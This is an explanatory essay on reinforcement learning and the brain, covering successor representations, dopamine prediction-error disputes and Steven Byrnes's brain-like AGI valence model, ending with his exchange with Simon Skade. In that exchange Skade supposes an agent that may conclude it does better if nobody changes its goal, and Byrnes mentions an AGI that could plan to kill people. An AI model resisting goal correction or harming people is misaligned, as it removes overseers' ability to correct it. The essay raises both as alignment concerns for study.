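Suppose a building has two routes, A1 → A2 → A3 and B1 → B2 → B3, with a reward of 10 in room A3 and 1 in B3. Without discounting, A1 is worth 10 and B1 is worth 1. The agent then starts in A2 and B2 a few times and discovers a change. In one version, the two rewards have swapped places. In the other, the rewards have stayed in place, but A2 now leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. Either way, A1 is now worth 1 and B1 is worth 10, though the agent has not returned to either room.

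| What the agent uses | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored TD values | A1 = 10, B1 = 1 (wrong) | A1 = 10, B1 = 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | A1 = 1, B1 = 10 (right) | A1 = 10, B1 = 1 (wrong) |
| Full model | A1 = 1, B1 = 10 (right) | A1 = 1, B1 = 10 (right) |

When the rewards swap, the successor representation still correctly predicts one visit to A3 from A1, and the agent multiplies that predicted number of visits by the new reward of 1. If the routes swap instead, the agent learns that A2 leads to B3, but the entry for A1 still predicts a visit to A3. That prediction stays wrong until the agent walks from A1 to A2 again or replays that step in memory.

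The stored visits also depend on the agent's habits. Suppose A2 has a side door that the agent has never used, and the agent learns that the room behind the door now contains a reward of 20. The expected number of visits from A1 to that room is still 0, so the new reward adds nothing to the value of A1. A planner with a full model would find the route through the door.

Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people in 2017. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test with the same design. People first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they have not seen since the swap.

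Momennejad and colleagues found that people changed their preference more readily after the rewards changed than after the routes changed. Stored TD values would not have changed in either case, and a perfect model would have handled both changes equally well. People still adapted somewhat to new routes, which they could not have done with a successor representation alone. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favoured combining the successor representation with a model or with replay of past experience.

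A planner could show the same difference if it learned new rewards faster than new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task and included such a planner in its simulations. At each update, the planner corrects 90 per cent of the error in its reward estimates but only 30 per cent of the error in its routes. Uneven performance on the two changes therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a learner uses stored visits.

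Millidge and colleagues describe their separate values as a compressed successor representation. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of reward, an agent using the successor representation stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, and one using the separate values stored 36 × 3 = 108. The two agents adapted about equally well when a different object became valuable. The agent with separate values could not have adapted to a new kind of reward, whereas the successor representation can use any reward attached to a known state.

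### Dopamine and the TD error

The main biological evidence for TD learning comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that received juice shortly after a signal. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the expected juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than normal at the time it was due.

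The TD error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey has learned that the signal predicts juice. An unexpected signal gives an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, the expected juice gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Later experiments broadly agree, with exceptions. *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* cites studies in which dopamine release moved from the reward to the signal predicting it during learning, and others in which trained animals still released dopamine at both. There is also evidence that dopamine causes learning. Animals normally learn little about a new signal if an older one already predicts the reward. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the new signal as if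 the reward had been a surprise.

Dopamine also responds to changes in need faster than a single stored value could. Millidge and colleagues modelled an experiment in which rats pressed levers for food or sugar after eating their fill of one of them. The lever for the unwanted reward produced less dopamine than the other lever on the first trial, before it had delivered anything. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons but produced large peaks when the rats were short of salt. The rats were tasting the salt at the time, so this result shows that the reward itself had changed, not that the rats had revalued a signal in advance.

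If the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind than to another. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 neurons from one monkey and found that 7 responded differently to signals for juice and for banana, even after accounting for the monkey's preferences. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two. The sample is very small, but a single TD error sent to the whole brain would not produce these differences.

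In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the TD account. They proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find what came before it. Suppose a tone sounds ten times, food follows five of the tones, and food never comes without a tone. The chance that food follows a tone is 0.5, and the chance that a tone came before the food is 1. An animal that looks back learns the second number, and it can work out the first if it knows how often each event happens, since 1 × 5/10 = 0.5. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one of their tests, mice received sugar water at random times, and their dopamine response to it grew with experience. A TD error should not grow this way, because the mice expected no reward at first and their expectation could not fall below that.

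Lechen Qian and colleagues defended forward prediction in a 2025 study. They taught mice that a signal predicted a reward, then added extra rewards between the signals. The original signal lost more of its effect when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different signal announced them. Forward prediction accounts for this difference because unannounced rewards raise the reward expected at every moment, so the original signal adds less. Looking back from rewards to signals would not distinguish the two cases, since the same share of rewards follows the original signal in both.

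*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may come to treat two signals for the same reward as alike. Every signaled reward would then still follow a familiar kind of signal, which would protect what the mice had learned about the original signal. Supporters of the backward-looking account can also cite a newer paper, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, which reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. If rewards come a tenth as often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so the total learned in an hour is about the same. Standard TD models use a fixed learning rate for each trial, so they predict that mice given more trials in an hour will learn more. A TD model could match the result if its learning rate rose with the time between rewards, so the finding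 counts against the usual versions more than against prediction errors in general, and the dispute remains open.

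## Byrnes's account of the brain: a weighted sum over the parts of a thought

The experiments on rats and people suggest that brains use both stored values and knowledge of consequences, but they leave open how the two fit together in planning. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, proposes an answer in a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and think by the same principles as the human brain. He first published the series in early 2022 and announced a major revision in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). In his account, the brain scores a plan by adding up the learned values of the ideas in it, each weighted by how active that idea is. The world model determines how active each idea is.

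Byrnes presents this as his own current view and not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

### Thoughts, guesses and overrides

Byrnes divides the work among three parts of the brain. The thought generator, roughly the cortex, produces thoughts. A "thought" means everything the cortex is doing at a given moment, including what a person sees, remembers and intends, so a plan is one kind of thought. The thought generator contains the world model, which it learns mostly by predicting sensory input. The world model limits what a person can think. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't sincerely believe they are doing it now.

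A learned value function, mostly in the striatum, takes a thought as its input and estimates its valence. Valence is the brain's signal of how good the current thought is overall. The *Introduction* to Byrnes's series on valence describes it as closer to motivation than to pleasure. A thought with positive valence stays in mind, leads to related thoughts and can control the muscles. If the valence is negative, the thought generator drops the thought and produces another.

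Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which develop under genetic control and don't learn in the same way, set the actual valence. Most of the time they use the value function's estimate. They override it when they receive other evidence, for instance when the person stubs a toe. Byrnes describes this as a switch with two positions but expects the real brain to blend the two signals.

The hardwired circuits can't interpret an idea like "a cake for next week", so Byrnes proposes dozens to hundreds of smaller predictors. Each learns to estimate one thing that the circuits can use, such as whether the current thought will lead to eating, tears or the taste of salt. Suppose someone who feels sick thinks of phoning a bakery to order a cake for next week. A predictor links the thought to eating, and the circuits respond to the nausea by lowering the thought's valence, although the person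 will feel fine when the cake arrives. Byrnes gives a similar explanation for the rats that approached the salt lever, in which a prediction of salt overrode a bad stored value. He thinks the valence guess matters much more than the other predictors when the consequences are more than a few seconds away.

Byrnes's thought generator produces one full thought at a time, whereas TD-MPC2's planner compares hundreds of plans at once. Two plans would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons, so a person considers them in turn, thinking "I'll go to the gym" and then "what about the café?" If the second thought has lower valence, it fades and the first returns. Byrnes cites recordings from rats that seem to imagine one route and then the other when they reach a fork in a maze.

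### Going upstairs for a sweater

Suppose a person downstairs feels cold, thinks of a cozy sweater and spends thirty seconds walking upstairs to get it. When they put it on, circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the guess with a positive valence. But nothing good has happened yet during the walk, so the person needs some reason to keep going.

In Byrnes's account, the person is thinking "I'm going to put on my sweater", and the value function has learned to give thoughts like this a positive valence. The hardwired circuits receive no evidence against this guess, so they do not override it. The stairs don't need a value of their own for the person to climb them. If the person remembered halfway up that the sweater was in the wash, they would stop expecting to wear it, and the valence of climbing would fall before they reached the drawer.

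### The locked candy cabinet

Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* (2023, with a partial rewrite in June 2026) that the valence guess is roughly a weighted sum over the parts of a thought:

guess = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is how active a concept is in the current thought, and wᵢ is its learned weight in the value function. A thought about a teddy bear on a bed, for example, combines the values of this teddy bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed. How much each one counts depends on what the person is paying attention to.

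In one of Byrnes's examples, a person thinks of picking the lock on a cabinet and eating the candy inside. In another, a tired person would have to stand up to get some candy. The two can be combined with illustrative numbers. Suppose "eating candy" has a weight of +10 and "standing up while tired" has a weight of −4. Standing up is certain, so that concept is fully active, while "eating candy" is more active when the person expects the plan to work:

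| How the plan seems | Activity of "eating candy" | From candy | From standing up | Valence guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to work | 0.9 | +9 | −4 | +5 |
| Doubtful | 0.3 | +3 | −4 | −1 |

In the first case the person gets up. In the second, the thought generator drops the plan and something else comes to mind.

The world model predicts whether the plan would work, using what the person knows about locks. Wanting the candy doesn't let them decide to expect success. The value function determines whether the person wants the result. This requires no information about locks, only a positive weight for eating candy, which the function has because eating candy was rewarding in the past.

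If the activity of "eating candy" equals the probability of getting it, this sum is the expected return for a reward of 10 and a guaranteed penalty of 4. The person would then get up whenever the probability was above 0.4, as would a planner that multiplies the probability of each result by its value, the way TD-Gammon does. But TD-Gammon computes each probability as a separate number. In Byrnes's example, no concept of "probability of success" has a weight, and the person's confidence affects the score only through the activity of "eating candy".

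The sum can also differ from the reward that the world model would predict. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the thought of taking it feels mostly neutral to him. In his account, the weights change a lot when a person experiences something and very little when they read about it, which is why people don't become addicted to cocaine by studying it. A planner that simulated the drug's effects and added up the predicted rewards could give taking it a high score without ever having tried it.

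### How concepts get their weights

Byrnes's short summary of the learning rule is that whatever thought is active at the moment gets the credit. For a weighted sum, the simplest rule of this kind is

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(actual valence − guess)xᵢ

where α is the learning rate and the actual valence comes a fraction of a second after the guess. Suppose a child eats candy for the first time. The guess is 0, the taste causes an override of 10, and α = 0.5. If "eating candy" is fully active, its weight rises from 0 to 5. Without an override, the actual valence is just the guess for the next thought, so the rule moves each guess toward the one that follows it, as a TD update does.

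Several known features of learning follow from this rule. Once "eating candy" predicts the full valence, no error remains, so a new wrapper that appears with the candy gains no weight. Animals show the same effect when an older signal already predicts a reward. The rule can also credit the wrong thing, such as the underwear someone was wearing when they won a prize.

The timing of weight updates also matters. Suppose someone walking down the street is thinking about a television show when a stranger punches them in the back. If the weights changed immediately, the brain would wrongly lower the weights for the show. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the pain before it updates the weights.

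If a thought stays the same and no override comes, the guess equals the actual valence and nothing changes. Byrnes illustrates this with a story about fear, which he thinks the brain predicts the same way it predicts valence. As a student, the therapist David Burns was afraid of heights, and a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, it suddenly disappeared for good. In Byrnes's interpretation, the fear predictor kept giving the same output and the hardwired circuits didn't override it, so there was no error to learn from. Eventually a circuit that limits long, draining alarms overrode the prediction, and the resulting error retrained the predictor. Byrnes chose the story because it fits the model, so it isn't much of a test.

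### Lasting concepts

In the three-position game that illustrated TD learning, value moved back only one position per game. If the brain updates its weights every 0.3 seconds, a ten-minute bus ride to a restaurant contains 2,000 steps, and a holiday planned a month ahead is nearly nine million steps away. If value moved back one step per holiday, a person would need to take millions of holidays before it reached the moment of planning, but people can plan holidays with far less experience.

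Byrnes's answer is that some concepts stay active over time. "I'm getting lunch" is active when a person boards the bus and still active when they bite into the sandwich. Suppose all weights start at 0, the first bite causes an override of 8, and α = 0.25. Two concepts are fully active at that moment, "I'm getting lunch" and "chewing a sandwich", so the weight of each rises by 0.25 × 8 = 2. The next time the person boards the bus to the restaurant, "I'm getting lunch" is active again, so the guess is already 2. A learner whose concepts each covered only a single moment would still guess 0 on the bus, and would continue to do so for many more lunches.

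Blockades and other lasting features helped TD-Gammon in the same way. In Byrnes's account, the world model provides most of these features. It learns what "getting lunch" involves by predicting what happens, whether or not lunch is rewarding, and the value function then needs to learn only one weight. Early steps toward lunch therefore get their value largely because of the world model, even when it isn't simulating the journey step by step. One critic doubts that this is enough for very long plans, whose final goal a person rarely has in mind.

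A second kind of lasting pattern helps turn wishes into actions. After eating a slice of prinsesstårta (a Swedish layer cake), Byrnes wanted another. He describes a series of increasingly "real" thoughts about the cake, from idle musing to a possible plan, a decision, and finally a forkful on its way to the mouth. People would learn early in life that vague thoughts about something often come just before more definite ones, and that the most definite ones come just before the thing itself. One good bite of a new cake would then give value to the whole series of thoughts about it.

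If the weight is 10 and the activities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the four thoughts have valences of 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each step from daydreaming about the cake toward eating it raises the valence, so the more definite thought tends to replace the vaguer one.

### Pauses in learning

A TD update makes sense when one thought leads to the next, but people's thoughts also get interrupted. Suppose someone doing mathematics homework thinks of taking the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later an alarm reminds them of an appointment. If the first thought has a value of 3, the thought of the appointment has a value of −5, and α = 0.1, an ordinary update would lower the value of the first thought by 0.8. But the appointment provides no evidence about whether taking the square root was a good idea.

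Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero in such cases, which he calls "TD learning with sporadic power outages". The valence can then change suddenly without the brain learning from the change, so a person can leave a half-finished plan and find it just as attractive when they return. He thinks the cause is a known pause in the firing of certain cells in the striatum, which a surprising event can trigger.

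### The next override instead of the sum of rewards

Most of the earlier value functions estimate the sum of all future rewards, but Byrnes's estimates the next override, whenever it comes. Their training targets differ as follows:

| Value function | Target when a reward r arrives | Target when none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | r + γV(next state) | γV(next state) |
| Byrnes | r | V(next thought) |

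Without discounting, the two give the same values in a Go game whose only reward comes at the end. They differ when one reward follows another. If a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 per second, the return is −20 for 20 seconds of pain and −40 for 40 seconds. But Byrnes observes that he doesn't consider the longer pain twice as bad and soon forgets which was which. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the peak-end rule, in which people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. Byrnes accepts that a textbook value function could also fit these cases if the reward function were more complicated.

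Byrnes argues that predicting only the next override doesn't have to make a person dangerously short-sighted. In another of his examples, eating a jelly bean today means that a monster will bite off the person's arm tomorrow. If the jelly bean is worth +2 and losing the arm −100, the undiscounted return is −98, but the next override is +2. In his account, the person would still refuse the jelly bean because they are thinking about tomorrow, which makes "losing my arm" an active part of the thought, and its large negative weight outweighs the candy.

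This reply makes the evaluation depend more on the world model. A textbook value function that had learned from enough such incidents would give the jelly bean a low value even if the agent never thought about the monster. In Byrnes's model, a delayed harm lowers a thought's score only if the thought includes the harm or something else that has acquired a negative weight. He considers the difference unimportant for his overall account and thinks the brain may do something between the two.

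### Means and ends

A weight in the sum contains no information about how it arose. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out because he was thinking "I'll take out my phone and check Twitter". Only the second half of the thought, checking Twitter, was appealing. After many repetitions, taking out the phone had gained a positive weight of its own, and he began to do it without knowing why.

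The difference would show if he closed his Twitter account. Someone who takes out the phone only to check Twitter would stop at once, because the thought of taking it out would no longer include checking Twitter. Someone for whom taking out the phone has its own weight would keep doing it until enough disappointments had lowered that weight, like the rats that kept pressing a lever for a food they no longer liked.

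Byrnes used the phone example to argue that the brain has no deep distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it as an end. He removed that passage in January 2026, explaining that everything in it now seemed to him wrong, confused or redundant. The current posts still imply a weaker claim, because they describe one value function for everything a person wants. *Valence & Normativity* compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long. Both wants consist of positive valence and ultimately come from innate drives, social drives in the first case and a drive to save energy in the second.

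In this account, an innate drive is a circuit, not a goal. It produces a signal in certain conditions, such as negative valence when the body is injured. A goal such as "get out of debt" is made up of concepts a person has learned, which get their weights from these signals, often through many intermediate steps.

Byrnes suggests that designers could give a brain-like AGI a separate value function for each innate drive, much like Millidge and colleagues' separate values for salt and sugar. An observer could then see that a thought was attractive because of curiosity, for instance, even if the thought itself was impossible to interpret. The observer would know which drive was behind a weight, but still not whether the agent wanted the thing as a means or as an end.

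### Does activity track probability and delay?

The candy calculation works only if the activity of "eating candy" falls when the plan is less likely to succeed. Byrnes says that it should also fall if the candy is six hours away. The activity then combines probability and delay in one number, as the discounted probability of reaching a goal does. An activity of 0.3 could mean that candy is unlikely now or that it is certain tonight, and the two plans would get the same score unless some other concept distinguished them.

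A more serious problem is that people can think vividly about things they don't expect to happen. A reader of the posts compared imagining the taste of prinsesstårta with looking at a map to find a cash machine, so as to buy the eggs and milk to bake one. The daydream probably activates "eating prinsesstårta" more strongly, but the search for a cash machine is more likely to lead to eating the cake.

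Byrnes replied that people can tell workable plans from fantasies, so some signals in the cortex must distinguish the two. The value function would learn early in life that these signals help predict good outcomes. Fantasies would keep some value because they sometimes lead to plans. A fantasy can also cause an override directly, as when someone alone in bed thinks of something funny and laughs. Byrnes then revised his post so it no longer depends on exactly what makes a thought "real", though he still thinks the strength of a concept's activity is probably part of it.

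A separate signal for whether a plan is workable would not be enough in a plain sum. If "this is a workable plan" had a weight of +3, it would add 3 points to a workable plan to eat cake, but also to a workable plan to touch a hot stove, which should become less attractive the more workable it is. The signal would have to multiply the activity of the other concepts, or the world model would need separate concepts for an imagined cake and one the person expects to eat.

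There is some evidence that strength of activity carries this kind of information. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) combined brain imaging with an experiment that gave each participant only one critical trial, so that nobody could learn that some of the images were real. They found that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals, and that people judge what is real by how strong the combined signal is. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that "realness" is partly a matter of strength. But the participants were judging whether something was in front of them at that moment, which is different from judging whether a plan will work.

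In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that the way people use imagination to guide behaviour restricts how the brain can keep it separate from reality. Byrnes's model has such a restriction. Imagined candy must activate some of the same concepts as real candy, or the weights learned from eating candy would not apply to a plan. Imagined candy must also differ enough from real candy that the person gets up and eats some instead of being satisfied with the thought.

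### Combinations that a sum misses

A weighted sum gives each concept the same effect in every thought, but the value of many things depends on the situation. Suppose a person's comfort has these values:

| | In the cold | In the heat |
|---|---|---|
| Sweater on | +3 | −3 |
| Sweater off | −3 | +3 |

Putting on the sweater raises the value by 6 in the cold and lowers it by 6 in the heat, so "wearing a sweater" would need a weight of both +6 and −6. No set of weights for "wearing a sweater", "cold" and "heat" fits all four cases.

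A fourth concept, "being comfortable", solves the problem if the world model activates it in the two good cases. The value function then needs only one positive weight, but the world model has to combine the other concepts. The value function that Naderi and colleagues studied could learn from reward that a diamond was worth more to an agent with a pickaxe. Byrnes's value function could learn this only if the thought generator already had a suitable concept, such as "a diamond I can get".

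Thoughts about avoiding something are harder to explain. "I'm going to avoid the traffic" activates the concept of traffic, which has a negative weight, but people find the thought attractive. Similarly, the more someone dislikes an enemy, the more they like the idea of defeating them. In the June 2026 rewrite of *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes gives two answers:

- A person who plans to avoid traffic may mostly imagine driving on clear roads, which is simply a pleasant thought. They may also alternate between imagining the traffic jam and feeling relief that they won't be in it.
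- Only the guess is a weighted sum. When a person imagines an enemy's defeat, innate social drives can override the guess, and the actual valence need not follow the sum at all.

Byrnes is not sure of the details. A reader objected that he was choosing concepts after the fact to make the sum work, and asked how anyone could identify a person's concepts in advance. Byrnes replied that he had deliberately not justified the claim and that little else in the series depends on it. For most of his purposes, the guess only needs to be roughly linear in some circumstances. He also prefers not to help work out how the cortex forms concepts until researchers have made more progress on safety.

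The weighted sum is difficult to test because, without an independent way to list the concepts in a thought, one can explain any failure of the sum by adding another concept or an override. A test would need to measure the concepts first and then predict a new choice from them, as the probes and formulas for AlphaZero's value did with chess positions.

### Two descriptions of one outcome

Since valence belongs to a thought and not to the outcome, the same outcome can have several values. "I'll go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may have positive valence, while "I'll go to that loud, cold, smelly gym" has negative valence. Whether the person goes depends partly on which of these thoughts comes to mind.

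Byrnes gives an example in which this produces circular preferences. Someone has won a prize and can choose from three sets of plates. Set A has 5 lovely plates, set B has the same 5 lovely plates plus 10 ugly ones, and set C has 5 plates of ordinary quality. Suppose a lovely plate scores 10 for quality, an ordinary one 6 and an ugly one 1:

| Choice offered | What the person notices | Comparison | Preferred set |
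|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Number of plates | 5 against 15 | B |
| B or C | Average quality | 4 against 6 | C |
| C or A | Average quality | 6 against 10 | A |

The person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. An agent that gave each set one fixed value couldn't do this, because if it valued B above A and C above B, it would also value C above A. A weighted sum allows it because each comparison activates different concepts, even though the weights stay the same.

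Byrnes knows of no experiment with exactly these choices and expects that only some people would make them, though psychologists have found related reversals. If people do choose this way, the example supports his account of the brain and shows a weakness that a brain-like AGI could inherit. Byrnes thinks that such an AGI, like a person, could learn habits of thought that catch these mistakes, but its consistency would then come from training rather than the design of its value function.

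### Evidence from the brain

Byrnes gives several reasons to think the brain has learned predictors with hardwired overrides. They would help an animal prepare for food or danger in advance, so that it digests faster or escapes sooner. People salivate before they eat a cracker and feel nervous before a painful procedure. Even a very simple version would help a simple animal, so the system could have evolved gradually. Fruit flies have an array of small learning circuits, trained by dopamine, that may play a similar role.

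These arguments make the general design plausible but don't single out a weighted sum. Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof, and he has worked through his basic prediction circuit only in his head, without simulating it. In 2024 he deleted much of his earlier discussion of brain regions because he decided it was incorrect, and he dropped one piece of evidence about dopamine after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw corrected him.

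Byrnes considers a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues the closest, though imperfect, match to his view in the scientific literature. In their model, different dopamine neurons compute prediction errors from different subsets of the brain's features. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports a dopamine signal in one part of the striatum that responds to particular visual features, as the model predicts. The same signal could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem.

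Recordings from macaques provide more direct evidence that brains learn about separate features. In *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits*, researchers showed the animals objects that differed in several ways, only one of which determined the reward. Neurons in all four recorded areas, two in the frontal cortex and two in the striatum, signalled prediction errors for specific features. These errors most often concerned the kind of feature that determined the reward, and the signals contributed to the animals' later choices.

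The results support the idea that value attaches to features and not only to whole situations. They are weaker evidence for the exact rule, because in the simplest weighted sum all the active concepts learn from the same error, while these neurons carried different errors for different features. The features also belonged to objects that the animals could see, whereas Byrnes's account requires the same kind of learning to work for "eating candy" in a plan that the person has only just thought of.

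## The dispute over long plans: learned weights or the model's own estimates

Byrnes's weighted sum works most naturally for plans like fetching candy, whose result the person has enjoyed before. It is less clear how the sum could score a plan with hundreds of steps toward something nobody has done. Around March or April 2025, Simon Skade, who works on AI alignment and posts as Towards_Keeperhood, raised this problem with Byrnes in a long exchange of comments. Skade thought that a very capable agent would use its world model to estimate how good such plans are, and that its value function would mostly repeat those estimates. Byrnes thought that past rewards would still determine what the agent wants.

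The exchange started from a comment by Byrnes in *steve2152's Shortform*, a page of short posts that he opened in 2019. Byrnes used "outer misalignment" and "inner misalignment" for two ways an AGI can end up with goals its designers did not intend. He had noticed that these terms meant roughly the same as "specification gaming" and "goal misgeneralization", and he asked which terms to use.

### From asking about goals to relying on estimates

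Skade first worried that a second planner with its own goals might develop inside the thought generator and propose bad plans that the value function would score highly. Byrnes considered this unlikely. If programmers design the world model as a predictor, its training searches for accurate predictions rather than arbitrary programs, and there is little pressure to produce a planner when the programmers have already supplied one. He worries more that an agent whose parts all work as designed might make and carry out a plan to kill people.

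Skade agreed that the first idea had not been concrete enough and replaced it with a gradual process:

1. Faced with a hard problem, the agent happens to think "what are my goals here?" Its world model supplies an answer, and with that answer in mind the agent finds a better plan than usual. The question gains a positive weight.
2. The same happens with thoughts such as "check carefully whether this plan would achieve the goal", because the check turns up mistakes.
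3. Sometimes the world model's forecast for a plan disagrees with the valence guess, and the forecast proves more accurate. Learning shifts weight toward the forecast.
4. Eventually the world model estimates each plan's expected utility, meaning the average of how good its possible results are, weighted by their probabilities. The valence guess mostly copies this number.

Skade called the last stage "trusting" the world model. At this stage, the estimate has a large weight in the weighted sum, and the rest of the thought hardly affects the score. The agent then pursues whatever its world model represents as its goals, so a goal has become a kind of belief. Arguments can change it without any reward, and the agent may also conclude that it will achieve more if nobody changes its current goal.

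Long projects add another reason to expect this. Skade works on AI alignment mainly for the sake of a future in which happy people fill the galaxies, but rarely pictures that future while working on a technical subproblem. A large weight on the final outcome can't motivate a step if the agent isn't thinking about that outcome at the time. Skade suggested that the world model could work backwards from the value of the final goal to estimate the value of each subgoal, which the agent could then keep in mind while working on it. Suppose the final goal is worth 1,000 and solving a subproblem would raise the chance of reaching it from 0.10 to 0.12. Solving the subproblem is then worth 20. A TD learner would need to complete many such projects to learn this value, while a world model can calculate it before the first one.

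### One life or a thousand

The two kinds of scoring can lead to different choices. Skade pointed out that the thought of saving a thousand lives does not have a thousand times the valence of the thought of saving one. Suppose plan X will certainly save one life, and plan Y has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves none. On average, X saves 1 life and Y saves 100.

In the first row of the table, "one life saved" has a weight of 1 and "a thousand lives saved" has a weight of only 3. Each concept is as active as its outcome is likely, as in the candy example. In the second row, only "expected lives saved" has a weight. The third row uses the weights from the first and adds a weight of 0.01 for "expected lives saved".

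| What carries the weight | Plan X | Plan Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcomes | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | X |
| Expected lives saved | 1 | 100 | Y |
| The outcomes, plus 0.01 per expected life | 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | Y |

If the agent uses only weights on the outcomes, it chooses Y over X when Y's chance of success is above one in three. If it compares expected lives, a chance above one in a thousand is enough. The third row shows that the estimate can decide the choice even at a weight far too small for it to dominate the valence of ordinary thoughts. In this example, any weight on the estimate above about 0.007 makes the agent choose Y.

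The last two rows assume that a concept can be a hundred times as active in one thought as in another, which seems doubtful for neurons. But the world model could compare the plans itself and activate a concept such as "the plan that saves more lives on average" only for Y. If this concept has a weight of 1, Y scores 1.3 and X scores 1, and the value function doesn't have to handle a large number.

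All of these scores are weighted sums, so the example does not show that Byrnes has the mechanism wrong. Skade described two views of the value function. In the first, it applies simple rules to abstract thoughts without understanding them, and in the second, it has a good model of which thoughts are useful. Skade attributed the second view to Byrnes, who replied that he agreed much more with the first. The remaining dispute is about which concepts end up with weights and what keeps those weights tied to reward.

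### What gives an estimate its weight

Byrnes accepted that a person's world model could contain the concept "I will have high expected utility" and that this concept could acquire a high valence. Other things being equal, that person would then do whatever they believed would bring high utility. But he denied that "utility" could be defined arbitrarily. If he declared that his utility was the fraction of the world's shirts that have an odd number of buttons, he still wouldn't try to raise it. Doing so would seem pointless to him because nothing rewarding has ever been connected with it.

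On this view, the world model predicts which of two plans would reduce the risk of a catastrophe more, and the value function makes a lower risk attractive. Skade asked how a value function could learn that a high risk of human extinction is bad, when nobody has experienced it. Byrnes suggested that the thought of extinction brings up other thoughts, which have weights learned from ordinary life. For example, a person may imagine that a robot takeover would hurt, or that it would end friendship and the satisfaction of curiosity. The person may also have learned that people they admire consider extinction bad.

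Byrnes also objected to the idea that a value function would learn to rely on estimates because this helps with long tasks. A TD update is a simple equation and can't adjust weights for benefits that haven't occurred yet. For "high expected utility" to gain weight, thoughts that contain it must regularly come before rewards. Skade's gradual process could partly meet this condition, since careful estimates also help with short tasks that bring rewards soon. The weight learned on short tasks would then also apply to long tasks whose rewards are still far away.

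Skade imagined an expert from a fictional society who has trained for years to estimate the expected utility of every action and every next thought. If the training rewarded productive thinking, productive thinking would feel good whatever it was for, and the expert could go on to pursue almost any goal. Byrnes answered that this assumes learning stops after training. He gave the example of a woman who has always liked jazz but is now depressed. She puts on some jazz, doesn't enjoy it and turns it off, and she learns not to put it on in this mood. Productive thinking would lose its appeal in the same way if the rewards stopped. Skade agreed that the hypothesis was unrealistic for this reason.

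The correction works well for music because the listener expects to enjoy it within seconds. It is harder to see how it would work for a plan to prevent a disaster thirty years from now, because there is no moment along the way when the reward is due and fails to arrive. In Byrnes's own learning rule, a valence guess stays the same unless something overrides it, so the weights behind a long plan keep tracking reward only if something rewards or punishes the person along the way.

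### Approval along the way

Byrnes thinks other people's approval makes the early steps of a long plan rewarding. Someone who is saving money for a car is usually proud to tell friends about it, so saving is rewarding from the first month, not only when they buy the car. People often distrust anyone who takes the first step of a long plan without such approval. His example is "earning to give", in which someone takes a high-paying job to donate the money to charity. He expects most people who hear of this to suspect that the person is lying or that something is wrong with them. He adds that in most fiction only the villains make clever plans, while heroes do what earns immediate approval.

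Byrnes accepts that people can care about the distant future. A person's brain may have settled on the idea that working for good long-term outcomes is admirable, so the person sincerely works for them and gets the reward immediately. Narrower projects that serve the same purpose can come to feel admirable too. Long chains of steps also strain memory less than Skade supposed, because a person can think "I'm following the instructions" without listing every step.

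These are everyday observations, not measurements, but Skade accepted that they probably describe how people, Skade included, stay motivated during long projects. This was a substantial concession, because it meant that the human value function probably doesn't copy the world model's estimates of expected utility. However, Skade distinguished between being motivated to work at all and choosing which project to work on. Suppose two research projects would each earn a person approval worth 5 points. The person estimates that one would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the other by 0.3, and adds 0.1 points to a project's score for each 0.1 percentage points of reduction. The projects score 5.1 and 5.3. Approval supplies almost all of the motivation for both, but it is the same for each, so the person chooses between them based on the estimated reduction in risk. Over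 a career, many such choices could determine which distant outcome the person brings about.

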